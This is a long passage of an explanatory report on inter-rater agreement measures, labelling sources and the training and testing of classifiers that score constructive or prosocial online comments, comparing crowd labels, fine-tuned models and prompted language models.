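Researchers measure how often raters agree to find out whether they are applying the same definition. The simplest measure is the percentage of comments on which two raters give the same answer. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call it flawed in nearly every important respect, mainly because the percentage that chance would produce is not fixed. Two raters who say "no" to almost everything will agree on almost every comment, even if they haven't read them.

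Krippendorff's alpha, which they recommend as the standard, corrects for this by counting disagreements:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed among the raters, and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if their answers were unrelated to the comments. When the raters agree perfectly, D<sub>o</sub> is 0 and alpha is 1. Alpha is 0 when they disagree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they disagree more often.

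For two raters giving yes-or-no answers, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces this to a short formula:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n<sub>yes</sub> × n<sub>no</sub>)

Here n is the total number of answers, d is the number of comments on which the raters differ, and n<sub>yes</sub> and n<sub>no</sub> are the numbers of yes and no answers.

Suppose two raters judge 100 comments for compassion. Both say yes to 5, both say no to 85, and they differ on 10, so they agree on 90% of the comments. Of their 200 answers, 20 are yes (two for each of the 5 shared comments and one for each of the 10 disputed ones) and 180 are no. If those answers were shuffled and paired at random, about 18 of the 100 pairs would differ. The raters differ on 10, about 45% fewer, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 10) / (20 × 180), or about 0.45. They agree on only 5 of the 15 comments in which at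 least one of them found compassion.

Alpha depends heavily on how common the attribute is. Suppose the same raters label another batch, in which both say yes to 45 comments, both say no to 45, and they again differ on 10. They still agree on 90%, but alpha is now 0.80. Oversampling comments with a rare quality can therefore raise alpha even if the raters are no better at recognising it.

Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. These thresholds are conventions, and a project can justify a lower one if mistakes would do little harm. But Hayes and Krippendorff insist that the test is whether the remaining disagreement is small enough for the intended use, not whether agreement beats chance.

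They also set conditions for the data that go into the formula. Raters must work independently from shared instructions, the comments must be roughly a random sample of those the researchers want to describe, and another team should be able to find similar raters. Labelling projects often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Jigsaw's benchmark

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues suspected that agreement was low partly because crowd workers label in isolation and cannot ask what a definition means or learn how others read it. In their first pilot, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25. In the second, after they reworded the definitions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43. They used a slower process to label the dataset itself, which has 11,973 comments.

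The researchers recruited two groups of four people through a staffing agency, after interviews in which candidates labelled examples and explained their reasoning aloud. Each group had three 90-minute training sessions, then practiced alone. The raters then worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks, starting at $15 an hour, or about $2,550 each before raises and bonuses. Each group met online every week with one of the researchers to review the raters' performance from the week before and the comments they had found hard. Over time these meetings became mostly a check on morale, because hostile comments wore the raters down. One described the work as sometimes "disillusioning and demoralizing".

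Raters still worked quickly. They had to label at least 30 comments an hour, later raised to 40 for the faster group, and some managed 60. With six attributes per comment, they had about 20 seconds for each judgement at 30 comments an hour and 10 seconds at 60.

The researchers compared the results with an older dataset of similar size, which crowd raters had labelled from a template without any feedback:

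| Attribute | Alpha, ordinary crowd labels | Alpha, trained raters who met weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Respect | no comparison | 0.489 |
| Compassion | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |

Alpha was higher for all five attributes that had a comparison figure, by 0.248 on average. Agreement on curiosity improved most, perhaps because curious comments usually contain a question, and raters can settle in one meeting whether rhetorical questions count. Agreement on reasoning improved least. Its definition combines several requirements, and raters can disagree on any of them.

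Even the best of these figures is below 0.667. On reasoning and compassion, the trained raters still disagreed more than half as often as they would have by chance. This agreement is poor by the usual standards for research data, although a classifier trained on many such labels can average out some of the noise.

### Whether better agreement means better labels

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the two groups of raters judged different comments. A fair test would have given both groups the same ones. If the new batch contained more clear cases, alpha would have risen even without training. The researchers noticed a similar effect in weeks when the comments were more toxic. Reasoning and compassion were scarce, and agreement about them fell as raters went looking for examples.

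The lowest alpha among the trained raters, 0.435, is about the same as the highest among crowd workers in the second pilot, who used the improved definitions. This suggests that training and discussion improved agreement beyond what better wording achieved. But the researchers had chosen the six attributes partly on the basis of the pilots, so the final list may have favoured those that people could agree on. The pilots also measured intensity, and alpha can change a good deal with the kind of scale. In one example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people judged the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.48 when all disagreements counted the same.

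The weekly meetings raise a more serious doubt. The raters labelled alone, but they spent about an hour each week learning how the others thought, and several said this had changed how they labelled. By the end, each group shared labelling habits that weren't in the codebook, which the researchers had stopped revising after training. The higher alpha therefore shows that people who talk every week come to label alike, but not that strangers using the same codebook would give the same labels, which is what Hayes and Krippendorff mean by reliability. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues don't report giving the finished codebook to new raters, which would be the natural check.

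They would probably reject some of this criticism. In their view, a correct label for something like compassion comes from interpretation and debate, so discussion between raters is part of the measurement. They cite the philosopher Sally Haslanger for the idea that observers in different social positions can together be more objective than one observer alone. This view has some merit, because a rater who knows local slang or a religious custom can correct a colleague's misreading. One rater said that an Asian-American background and time spent abroad had helped with comments about Hawaii and Japan.

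The argument only works, though, if the raters have different perspectives. Seven answered an anonymous survey at the end. Three described themselves as very liberal, three as slightly liberal, and one preferred not to say. None identified as moderate or conservative, although the project was meant to find comments that bridge political divides. All seven lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area, lived alone and had a university degree, and six were under 40. They varied more in gender and ethnicity.

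Raters' beliefs can shift their labels systematically, and a measure of agreement within a like-minded group cannot detect this. One of the raters admitted that "Anything involving very far right politics was very difficult to remain unbiased." Suppose one comment describes gun owners as a danger to decent society and another says the same of transgender activists. Under the codebook, both should count as alienation. A group of liberals might unanimously mark only the second, and alpha would still be perfect. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that they needed more diverse viewpoints, and that some raters did not know enough about Canadian politics or Catholic teaching to follow the comments.

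### Newspaper editors' picks

Some newspapers pay people to choose good comments. The New York Times, for example, highlights comments that its staff find interesting or thoughtful. According to *Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (2020), Kolhatkar and Taboada used these picks in 2017 as positive examples of constructive comments, and used Yahoo News comments that raters had judged unconstructive as negative examples. Editors' picks are free for researchers to use. They also come from professionals who know the article and the discussion around it, unlike a crowd rater looking at a single comment.

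But the newspaper has already filtered the pool that the picks come from. *Conversations with Data* (2024) notes that moderators at the Times read comments before publication and accept "articulate, well-informed remarks that are relevant to the article". A classifier trained to separate Times picks from rejected Yahoo comments could do well simply by telling the two websites apart. Using unpicked Times comments as the negative examples wouldn't solve the problem, because many of them are probably just as good. The editors had room for only a few picks and never judged the rest unconstructive.

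*The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) examines 1.2 million comments on 5,874 articles that the Austrian newspaper Der Standard published in September and October 2022. Staff and volunteer moderators had pinned 0.5% of the comments to the top of a discussion. Pinned comments tended to have a more varied vocabulary, more sentences, a higher reading level and a more positive tone, and they more often addressed someone as "you". Comments by users with more followers were also more likely to be pinned.

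Timing had a bigger effect than any of these. A comment that came one standard deviation later (on a logarithmic scale of hours since the article appeared) had about 70% lower odds of a pin. Comments under science articles had nearly four times the odds of those under domestic news. A classifier trained on pins without allowing for these differences would treat an excellent comment posted the next morning as a negative example. The statistical model behind these findings was almost useless for predicting individual pins, partly because pins are so rare, but also because much of what the editors saw in a comment lies outside the features the researchers measured.

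Readers' votes are another free source of labels, far more plentiful than editors' picks, but readers favour somewhat different comments. At Der Standard, they preferred shorter and simpler comments that stayed close to the article. Böwing and Gildersleve compared the pinned comments in each discussion there with an equal number of the most upvoted ones and found an average overlap of 59.5%. They cite an earlier study of the New York Times that found only 17.2%. New York Times readers favoured direct and confrontational comments that matched their own views, while editors chose more articulate and conciliatory ones. The Der Standard figure may overstate how far readers and editors agree, because pinning a comment lets more people see it and vote for it.

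People pay more attention to the earliest comments and to those that start a thread, so a comment's upvote count partly reflects when and where it was posted. *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, which uses upvotes and replies to avoid the cost of raters, has to account for a comment's rank in the discussion.

### What happened next in a conversation

Researchers can also record what a comment led to instead of judging its qualities. This is closer to the purpose of ranking comments, because a comment full of hedges and thanks can still start a fight.

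Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Conversations Gone Alright*, applied this idea to 26 million conversations from Reddit, a site made up of topic-based communities called subreddits. Each conversation began with a comment replying directly to a post. The researchers used about 20 counts to describe what followed, including thanks, compliments, laughter, advice, links to useful websites, the number of turns two people took together, and toxic replies. They combined the counts into one score with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation.

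To test the score, two raters compared pairs of finished conversations and chose the more prosocial one in each pair. On 300 pairs that both judged, alpha was 0.78, well above any value in Jigsaw's table. The raters had three rounds of training, and choosing between two conversations is easier than deciding whether one comment passes a threshold. The combined score matched their choices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1.

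The raters' choices correlated most strongly with the length of the longest exchange between two people (0.62) and the total number of replies (0.60). Their correlations with the replies' average politeness (0.03) and supportiveness (0.05) were not statistically significant, and the absence of toxic replies was only moderately related. A label of this kind therefore favours comments that start discussions, which a provocative remark or an early position in the thread can do as well as kindness can. It also gives the writer credit for other people's behaviour.

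The same study shows that raters can agree without being right. Bao and colleagues showed raters only the opening comments of two conversations and asked which conversation would turn out better. Alpha was 0.59. If the raters' choices were split about evenly between the two options, they picked the same comment in roughly four pairs out of five. Yet they were correct only 56.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They evidently shared an idea of what a promising comment looks like, but it was mostly wrong, or at least of little use for prediction. The best model was correct 57.8% of the time. The test set held only about 340 pairs, so the model's lead over the raters would be about five pairs.

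The study shows that outcome labels have an advantage over judgements of single comments, which cannot be checked against a later event. It also suggests that if a first comment reveals so little about how a conversation will go, a classifier that sees only that comment will have trouble learning even a good label.

Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, used a narrower outcome, labeling each post with the average toxicity of its replies. They collected 1.44 million posts from 50 subreddits, with up to ten direct replies to each, and scored all the replies for toxicity with an OpenAI moderation model. Since bland posts may draw few toxic replies too, the researchers also scored how controversial each post's text is, using a model trained on 3,556 Wikipedia topics. At least ten raters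 per topic had judged whether people were likely to argue about it. A post that scores high for controversy and low for toxic replies counts as constructive conflict. Posts about student loan forgiveness and marijuana were among those that qualified, while posts about abortion and the Capitol riot of January 2021 tended to draw toxic replies.

A post's tone often doesn't match the replies it draws. About 8% of the posts were toxic, but 53% drew at least one toxic reply. A post's toxicity correlated at only 0.26 with the toxicity of its replies. Someone who labelled these posts by reading them, as Jigsaw's raters did, would have missed most of those that drew toxic replies.

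Machine labelling makes it possible to cover 1.44 million posts, but the labels include the moderation model's mistakes, as Seckin and colleagues acknowledge. Small error rates add up in a measure such as "at least one toxic reply". If the model wrongly flagged 3% of harmless replies, a post with ten civil replies would have about a 26% chance of counting as one that attracts toxicity. Averaging the scores, as the researchers did for their final label, reduces this problem. Their human checks were small. Two people labelled replies for toxicity and compared notes on a first set of 100. Their later agreement was strong (0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha), but it was measured on only 50 replies.

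Reddit's own moderators affect the labels too. Seckin and colleagues excluded replies that users or moderators had deleted, because the text was gone. Posts in a strictly moderated subreddit would therefore look better at resisting toxicity than they were, since the worst replies would often have disappeared before anyone could count them. The label also depends on who read the post. The 50 subreddits include both r/Conservative and r/Liberal, and the same sentence about gun laws could draw polite agreement in one and insults in the other, but a classifier that sees only the text has to give it the same score in both.

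## How labels are turned into a scoring model

Once raters have labelled a few thousand comments, developers need a program that gives similar labels to comments nobody has rated. They can fit a simple formula to countable features of the text, train an existing language model further on the labelled comments, or give a large language model the codebook and prompt it to label comments. These methods need very different amounts of labelled data and tend to fail in different ways.

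### Hand-chosen features

The oldest method uses features that a computer can count. The comment about the closed library, for example, might have 23 words, two sentences, one question mark, one modal verb ("could") and no connectives such as "therefore". The developer trains a simple model, such as a linear support vector machine, on these counts and the human labels. Training sets a weight for each feature to separate the weighted sums for constructive comments as far as possible from the sums for the others. To score a new comment, the program counts the same features, multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results.

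This method needs little computing power, and a developer can read the weights to see what drives a score. But the model uses only the features on the list, and none of the counts above reflects that the library comment proposes a solution. The model also gives weight to any feature that happens to correlate with the label. If the comments labeled constructive tend to be long, the library comment will probably score low because it is short.

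*An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (2024) adds language models to this older method. Its features include formality, politeness and propositional density (the number of propositions divided by the number of words). A developer can still read the weights, but a person or a model must first judge features like politeness.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning starts with a pretrained language model, often Google's BERT, which learned from a large body of text by predicting hidden words. The developer adds a small scoring layer on top and runs labelled comments through the model in batches. After each batch, the training procedure compares the scores with the human labels and adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the difference. The finished model scores a comment from its raw text, so the developer doesn't choose features.

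Developers often adjust only part of the model. Kolhatkar and colleagues changed only the top six layers of BERT. Jigsaw did something similar for its early classifiers of constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories, which Saltz and colleagues describe in a model card (a short technical summary). Jigsaw started from an encoder-only version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. An encoder represents a text as numbers. It doesn't write a continuation, but scoring doesn't require one. Jigsaw then used parameter-efficient tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves nearly all the original ones fixed. This saves computing and makes it harder for a large model to memorise a small training set.

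Each attribute had its own model. Jigsaw doesn't give the exact number of training comments or name the tuning technique, so outsiders couldn't rebuild the classifiers from the model card.

A fine-tuned model can learn any pattern that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, including differences that exist only because of how the developers collected them, such as which website each group came from. Developers may not notice, because they can't tell from the model's weights why it gives a particular score.

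### Prompting with the codebook

A prompted model needs only an instruction, not a training set. The instruction gives the codebook's definitions and the comment, and asks for an answer in a fixed form, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Researchers call the method zero-shot if the instruction contains no labelled examples and few-shot if it contains a few.

When a prompted language model mislabels a comment, it has typically used a different meaning of a word from the one in the codebook. Its labels can also change with the phrasing of the prompt or the version of the model. Some commercial models return only a label, without a confidence score, and yes-or-no labels alone don't let a feed rank a thousand comments finely.

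### Fractions, majorities and cut-offs

To train a model, the developer needs a target number for each comment. Jigsaw used the fraction of raters who said yes, while other projects use the majority answer, coded as 1 for yes or 0 for no.

The choice changes what the model learns. Many developers train with a penalty called cross-entropy:

penalty = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the target and p is the model's score. With a target of 0.6, the penalty is lowest (0.67) when the score is also 0.6, and it rises to 0.98 when the score is 0.9. If a majority vote has turned the target into 1, the penalty is 0.51 for a score of 0.6 and only 0.11 for a score of 0.9, so training pushes the score upwards.

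A model trained on fractions estimates what share of readers would see the attribute in a comment, while a model trained on majority votes estimates how likely it is that most of a panel would. If 60% of all possible raters would call a comment constructive, the ideal score from the fraction model is 0.6. The ideal score from the majority model depends on the size of the panels, because a majority would say yes in about 65% of three-person panels but about 98% of 101-person panels. Jigsaw presents its scores as the share of readers who would see the attribute. In the model card's example, "What did you mean by that?" might score 0.8 for seeking understanding, meaning that a reader has an 80% chance of seeing the comment that way.

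Kolhatkar and colleagues combined the three to five answers for each comment into a number between 0 and 1 and labelled the comment constructive if the number was above 0.5. Raters disagreed on a third of the comments, which the final labels don't show. About 10% of comments fell between 0.4 and 0.6, where replacing one rater could easily have reversed the label.

A second cut-off may come in when a site uses the finished model. Sorting doesn't need one, and Saltz and colleagues simply showed readers the ten comments with the highest scores. A site that wants to award a badge or highlight a comment does need one, and developers usually choose it by trying several values on labelled comments that they kept out of training. Raising the cut-off usually improves precision, the share of flagged comments that raters also marked, but lowers recall, the share of rater-marked comments that the model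 finds. Researchers often report the F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both parts are high.

A cut-off that works on test data can fail on a live site, because researchers include a larger share of good comments in their datasets than the site has. Lukito and colleagues tested their connective-language classifier on 1,000 posts, half of them connective, and it reached a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.84. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 15% of the non-connective posts. On a forum where 5% of posts are connective, it would correctly flag about 42 of every 1,000 posts and wrongly flag about 141, so its precision would fall to 23%.

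### The 12,000 news comments

Two 2017 models by Kolhatkar and Taboada predate the larger dataset. The first was trained on existing collections of argumentative writing and labelled 72.59% of its test comments correctly, against a baseline of 49.44%. The second, from *Using New York Times Picks to Identify Constructive Comments* (2017), was trained on editors' picks and Yahoo comments and reached an F1 of 0.84 on 1,121 comments.

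In 2020 Kolhatkar, Taboada and their co-authors at Jigsaw replaced these borrowed labels with ones made for the purpose. Crowd raters in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia earned 8 cents per judgement. They read each comment and the article it responded to, then filled in the questionnaire. Raters had to answer at least 70% of test questions correctly to stay in the project.

The average alpha for the overall verdict was 0.71, up from 0.49 in the 2017 dataset and higher than any figure in Jigsaw's later benchmark. The design may account for some of this, since removing raters who depart from the researchers' own answers tends to raise agreement among the rest. The labels were also close to evenly split, with 6,516 constructive comments and 5,484 others, which favours a high alpha.

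A statistical model that used only these characteristics predicted well whether a comment was judged constructive, with an F1 of 0.87. Encouraging dialogue counted most in a comment's favour, closely followed by offering a solution, and a personal story counted least. Every constructive comment had at least one constructive characteristic, but so did some non-constructive comments.

Raters' judgements of whether a comment was constructive correlated with whether they agreed with it, at 0.56. To test how much agreement influenced the constructiveness labels, the researchers took comments that at least one rater agreed with and another disagreed with, and picked one rater from each side at random. These pairs gave the same constructiveness label 81.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.57. Most labels were therefore the same despite the difference of opinion, although the alpha was lower than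 for the whole dataset.

The researchers then trained models on 80% of the comments and tested them on the remaining 20%. They compared support vector machines using different groups of features with neural networks that read the text itself. To see whether the results would carry over to other websites, they also trained on the 2020 comments and tested on a mixture of New York Times picks and Yahoo comments, and then did the reverse. These are the F1 scores for some of the models:

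| Model | Trained and tested on the 2020 comments | Trained on the 2020 comments, tested on Times and Yahoo | Trained on Times and Yahoo, tested on the 2020 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length features only | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Text quality (readability, spelling and similar) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Words and short phrases | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Signs of argument ("therefore", "may") | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
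| Perspective's toxicity scores | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| All features | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The toxicity scores did badly, as expected from their near-zero correlation with constructiveness. Surprisingly, the four measures of length in the top row (the numbers of words and sentences, the average word length and the average sentence length) did as well as BERT. Adding all the other features made the result slightly worse.

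People who have something to contribute tend to write more, so length is a reasonable clue that a comment is constructive. Kolhatkar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which New York Times picks averaged 127 words and other comments 82. In the 2020 data, word count correlated with the constructive label at 0.65. But a site that ranked comments by length would reward padding, and anyone could work out how to raise their rank.

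To test whether the models relied too heavily on length, the researchers compared the comments each model wrongly called constructive with the constructive comments it missed. They couldn't just check whether scores rose with length, because people also labelled longer comments constructive more often. If a model relied too heavily on length, the first group should be longer than the second, and this was true of every model. The difference was about 50% for the model using all the features, 32% for BERT and 20% for the convolutional network. Among the errors, the correlation between score and length was 0.75, 0.56 and 0.32 respectively.

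A convolutional network slides small filters along the text and keeps only the strongest match for each filter, however long the text is. The researchers credit this design for the result and recommend such networks for products that highlight good comments. They go too far in concluding that these networks don't learn to depend on length, because the correlation with length is still 0.32 and a longer text gives each filter more chances to find a strong match. They also didn't test this directly by padding a short, empty comment with more empty sentences and scoring it again.

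The transfer results suggest that the quality of labels matters more than their quantity. On the small crowd-labelled test set from 2017, a support vector machine trained on 9,600 of the new comments scored 0.87, against 0.84 for one trained on 30,325 comments from the Times and Yahoo. When the researchers trained on the Times and Yahoo data and tested on the new comments, BERT and the convolutional network did worse than a simple model of words and phrases. They suspect this happened because the positive and negative examples came from different sources, and the neural networks may have learned that difference better.

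### Fine-tuned and prompted models compared

More recent projects have tested prompted models against human labels. Lukito and colleagues did so for connective language and Dencker and colleagues for replies to hate, and both also tested fine-tuned models. D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, tested prompted models on posts whose writers recognise the limits of their own knowledge, and on posts that show the opposite, intellectual arrogance.

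| Quality | Labelled texts | Agreement between raters | Trained model (F1) | Prompted model (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connective language | 14,107 posts from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook | alpha 0.73 | BERT, 0.85 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.48 |
| Intellectual humility or arrogance | 359 Reddit posts | kappa 0.63 | simple model using Perspective scores, 0.67 | GPT-4.1, 0.74 |
| Constructive response to hate | 7,388 pairs of a post and a reply, in English and Danish | alpha 0.45 (English), 0.36 (Danish) | multilingual E5-large, 0.88 | Jev, 0.78 |

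The projects averaged their F1 scores in different ways, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.48, no better than random guessing, which would score about 0.50 on an evenly split test set. But its answers correlated at 0.46 with Perspective's reasoning score and at only 0.09 with the human labels, so it seems to have given higher ratings to thoughtful posts in general. The codebook is narrower. It counts phrases such as "imo" (in my opinion) as signs of openness, and one of the researchers' examples of connective language ends "certainly not very smart or cool imho". BERT could learn this convention from thousands of examples, while GPT-3.5 had only a short definition, though it mentioned hedging.

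BERT's score probably overstates its performance. Lukito and colleagues gathered many of the posts by searching for 12 phrases, including "imo" and "I hear you", and some of those phrases also helped to define the label. BERT's F1 was 0.98 on Twitter posts but 0.76 on Reddit posts. The researchers also drew their 1,000 test posts from the full labelled set and don't say whether they excluded the ones BERT had trained on. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this comparison is weak evidence of what a prompted model can do now.

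Lukito and colleagues checked their definition of connective language with a survey of 621 Americans. Ratings differed by gender, race or politics on only 2 of 40 posts. But the researchers counted ratings only from people who had first judged four sample posts in line with the codebook, which may have excluded those who saw connective language differently.

D'Alonzo and colleagues had 359 posts, too few for fine-tuning to be promising, so they used them all to check a zero-shot prompt. Three raters labeled the posts in rounds, discussed disagreements and settled every label by consensus, which took about 40 hours. Some parts of the codebook remained difficult. The raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.91 on whether a writer "seeks out new information" but 0.22 on "close-minded absolutism."

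The best prompt in the study gave the definitions and asked whether a post was humble, arrogant or neutral. Asking for the detailed labels one at a time didn't help. Adding the earlier comments in the thread made the results worse, although the human raters had read them. When the prompt included examples, the model focused on their incidental features. The choice of model also affected the results: GPT-4o scored 0.52 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.69 when given the same prompt.

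GPT-4.1's overall score of 0.74 beats the 0.47 that a model would get by calling everything neutral. It did worse on humble and arrogant posts, with F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.56, and it mistook about 40% of each for neutral. Its overall score would probably be a little lower on new posts, because the researchers picked the prompt partly by its score on the same 359 posts. They say they needed no separate test set because they trained nothing. GPT-4.1 gave no measure of confidence. The researchers coded its answers as −1, 0 and 1 and averaged them over each person's posts, which works for studying how people write but wouldn't help a feed to rank individual posts.

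Dencker and colleagues wanted a small model that researchers could run on their own computers. They fine-tuned four multilingual models to judge whether each reply is constructive, whether it is hateful, and whether it agrees with the post above it. The model returns a probability for every possible answer to each question, including "unclassifiable", and the most probable answer becomes the label.

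The best model, multilingual E5-large, averaged 0.820 over the three questions when given the parent post as well as the reply, up only slightly from 0.816 with the reply alone. One of the other models got worse when given the parent post. These results are odd for a question like agreement, which seems to depend on what the reply is answering.

These figures look high next to alphas of 0.45 and 0.36. Most replies were not constructive, so much of a model's score comes from replies that are easy to label as not constructive. Its F1 for the constructive replies alone was 0.79. The researchers also dropped 640 English tweets, 11% of the sample, because the raters split three ways with no majority. They reported results on the same 20% of the data they used to choose the best version of each model. A separate test set would have given a fairer estimate.

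In October 2026 Dencker and colleagues ran Jev, a commercial zero-shot classifier, on all 7,388 pairs with the definitions from the codebook. Jev found 88% of the replies that raters considered constructive, but half of the replies it labelled constructive were not, according to the raters. In Danish, more than three-quarters were not. Jev was much better at detecting whether a reply agrees with the post above it, with an average of 0.69, close to the fine-tuned model's 0.72. The team used English instructions for both languages and didn't tune the prompt. Since Jev labelled too many replies constructive, a higher cut-off might have narrowed the gap on constructiveness. Prompting seems to work better for a familiar idea like agreement than for one project's own definition of "constructive".

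### Building a classifier after Perspective

Jigsaw stopped handling requests to use Perspective in February 2026, ten months before the service closes. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, one participant asked whether to switch to general language models. Another said yes, with automation rules to act on the results. A forum operator complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for their community and was told that the model was already several versions out of date.

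Developers who want to score good qualities rather than toxicity can reuse published work. Lukito and colleagues have released their BERT model, codebook and labelled posts, and Dencker and colleagues have put their best models online. The 12,000 news comments are also available, with the code for training on them. None of these uses Jigsaw's definitions of curiosity or compassion, so anyone who wants to score those attributes will have to write a prompt or collect new labels.

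Dencker and colleagues list the exact version of each model they started from, so another team can repeat the work later. A site that relies on a commercial model may have to move to a new version when the provider retires the old one, and a cut-off chosen for the old model may not suit its replacement. The site will need to run a set of its own labelled comments through each new version before trusting the scores.

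## How scores are tested against human judgement

The usual test of a classifier compares its scores with human labels on a held-out set of comments, which its developers kept out of training. Saltz and colleagues describe this test for Jigsaw's early classifiers of constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories, each with its own held-out set.

A held-out test set usually comes from the same websites and raters as the training set, so a good result applies only to comments like those. The test set also inherits any bias in how the researchers picked comments to label. If the older model that Schmer-Galunder and colleagues used to find promising comments missed compassionate jokes, the test set will contain few of them, and missing them will barely lower a new classifier's score.

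### Precision, recall and AUC

Suppose a news site has 1,000 comments, and careful readers would call 50 of them curious. A classifier correctly labels 80% of the curious comments and 80% of the others. It flags 40 of the 50 curious comments and 190 of the other 950, for 230 flags in all. Its recall is 80% (40 of 50), but its precision is only 17% (40 of 230). Its accuracy, the share of all comments it gets right, is 80%, which is lower than the 95% a program would reach by never flagging anything.

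As with connective language, precision is low because the quality is rare. On a test set in which half the comments are curious, the same classifier looks much better:

| Measure | 50 curious comments in 1,000 | 500 curious comments in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 17% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| AUC | about 0.88 | about 0.88 |

Researchers calculate the AUC ("area under the curve") from the scores, without choosing a cut-off. They pair each of the 50 curious comments with each of the 950 others, which gives 47,500 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the curious comment has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a classifier that is right on 80% of each group has an AUC of about 0.88, which means it orders about 41,800 of the pairs correctly.

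On held-out comments, Jigsaw's classifiers had AUCs of 0.857 for constructiveness, 0.873 for curiosity and 0.957 for personal stories. Personal stories are probably easier to spot because people tell them in recognisable ways, such as "Four years ago I was...". But each figure comes from a different test set, so differences between the comments may explain part of the gap. Calculating an AUC also requires dividing comments into positive and negative groups. Jigsaw's labels were the fraction of raters who saw the attribute in a comment, and the model card doesn't specify which fractions counted as positive.

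The AUC is the natural measure for ranking, but it weights every pair equally, and readers see only the top of a list. Under the bell-curve assumption, about seven of the ten highest-scoring comments on the imaginary site would be curious, a much higher share than the 17% precision. But the AUC doesn't guarantee a good top ten. Suppose another classifier gave its 20 highest scores to rhetorical questions and ordered everything else perfectly. Its AUC would be 0.98, and its top ten would contain no curious comments. Jigsaw's classifier may have had a milder form of this problem. One reader who saw the ten comments with the highest curiosity scores thought they seemed like "rhetorical questions that I wouldn't respond to".

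The AUC also does not test whether a score can be interpreted as its makers claim. Jigsaw presents a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a reader would see the attribute in a comment. Halving every score would make that interpretation false but leave the AUC unchanged, because the comments would stay in the same order. To test whether scores are accurate as probabilities, a property called calibration, researchers would have to collect comments that scored about 0.8 and see whether about 80% of raters saw the attribute in them.

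Perspective's toxicity score does badly on this kind of check. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), when Perspective rated a comment 90% likely to be toxic, participants agreed that it was toxic only 45% of the time. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not. Toxic comments make up a much smaller share of real comment sections, so the scores will tend to be too high there, for the same reason that precision fell from 80% to 17% in the example.

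### The ceiling set by disagreement between raters

Even a perfect classifier can't fully match labels that are partly noise. Suppose each rater gives the typical answer, the one most people would give, 80% of the time and errs independently the rest of the time. Two such raters will agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions. A model that always gave the typical answer would agree with one rater on 80% of them, and no model could reliably do better. If the label were the majority answer of five such raters, the same model would agree with it about 94% of the time.

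The ceiling can be very low for a rare quality. In the earlier alpha example, two raters both found compassion in 5 of 100 comments and differed on 10. If each rater alone said yes to 5 of those 10, and one rater's answers serve as the labels, the other has a precision of 50%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.5. A classifier with the same F1 would look poor in a published table, even though it did as well as a second human. Those raters' alpha was about 0.45, close to the figure for Jigsaw's trained raters on compassion.

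*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) criticises F1 scores and accuracy mainly because the highest achievable score differs from task to task, so nobody can tell whether a score is good without knowing the maximum for that task. A more informative test is whether the model predicts the average human judgement better than one additional human would.

### Alexandria's comparison with a single rater

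Alexandria is a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by values they choose, such as wisdom, humour or compassion. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025, *Alexandria*) took its 78 values from six published lists, three psychological and three about social media or recommendation systems. They removed platform-specific wording and other irrelevant details from the definitions where needed, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, instead of training their own classifier. The model scored posts as 0 (the value is absent or unclear), 1 (weakly present) or 2 (strongly present).

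To check the scores, the researchers drew two values at random from each list and, for each value, about 30 posts from the real feeds of people in their study. Five raters in the United States, recruited through Prolific, scored each post on the same scale. The researchers averaged the five scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. In 81.2% of cases, the model and the raters agreed on whether the value was present. The model's average error in scoring the value's strength was 0.45 out of a possible 2.

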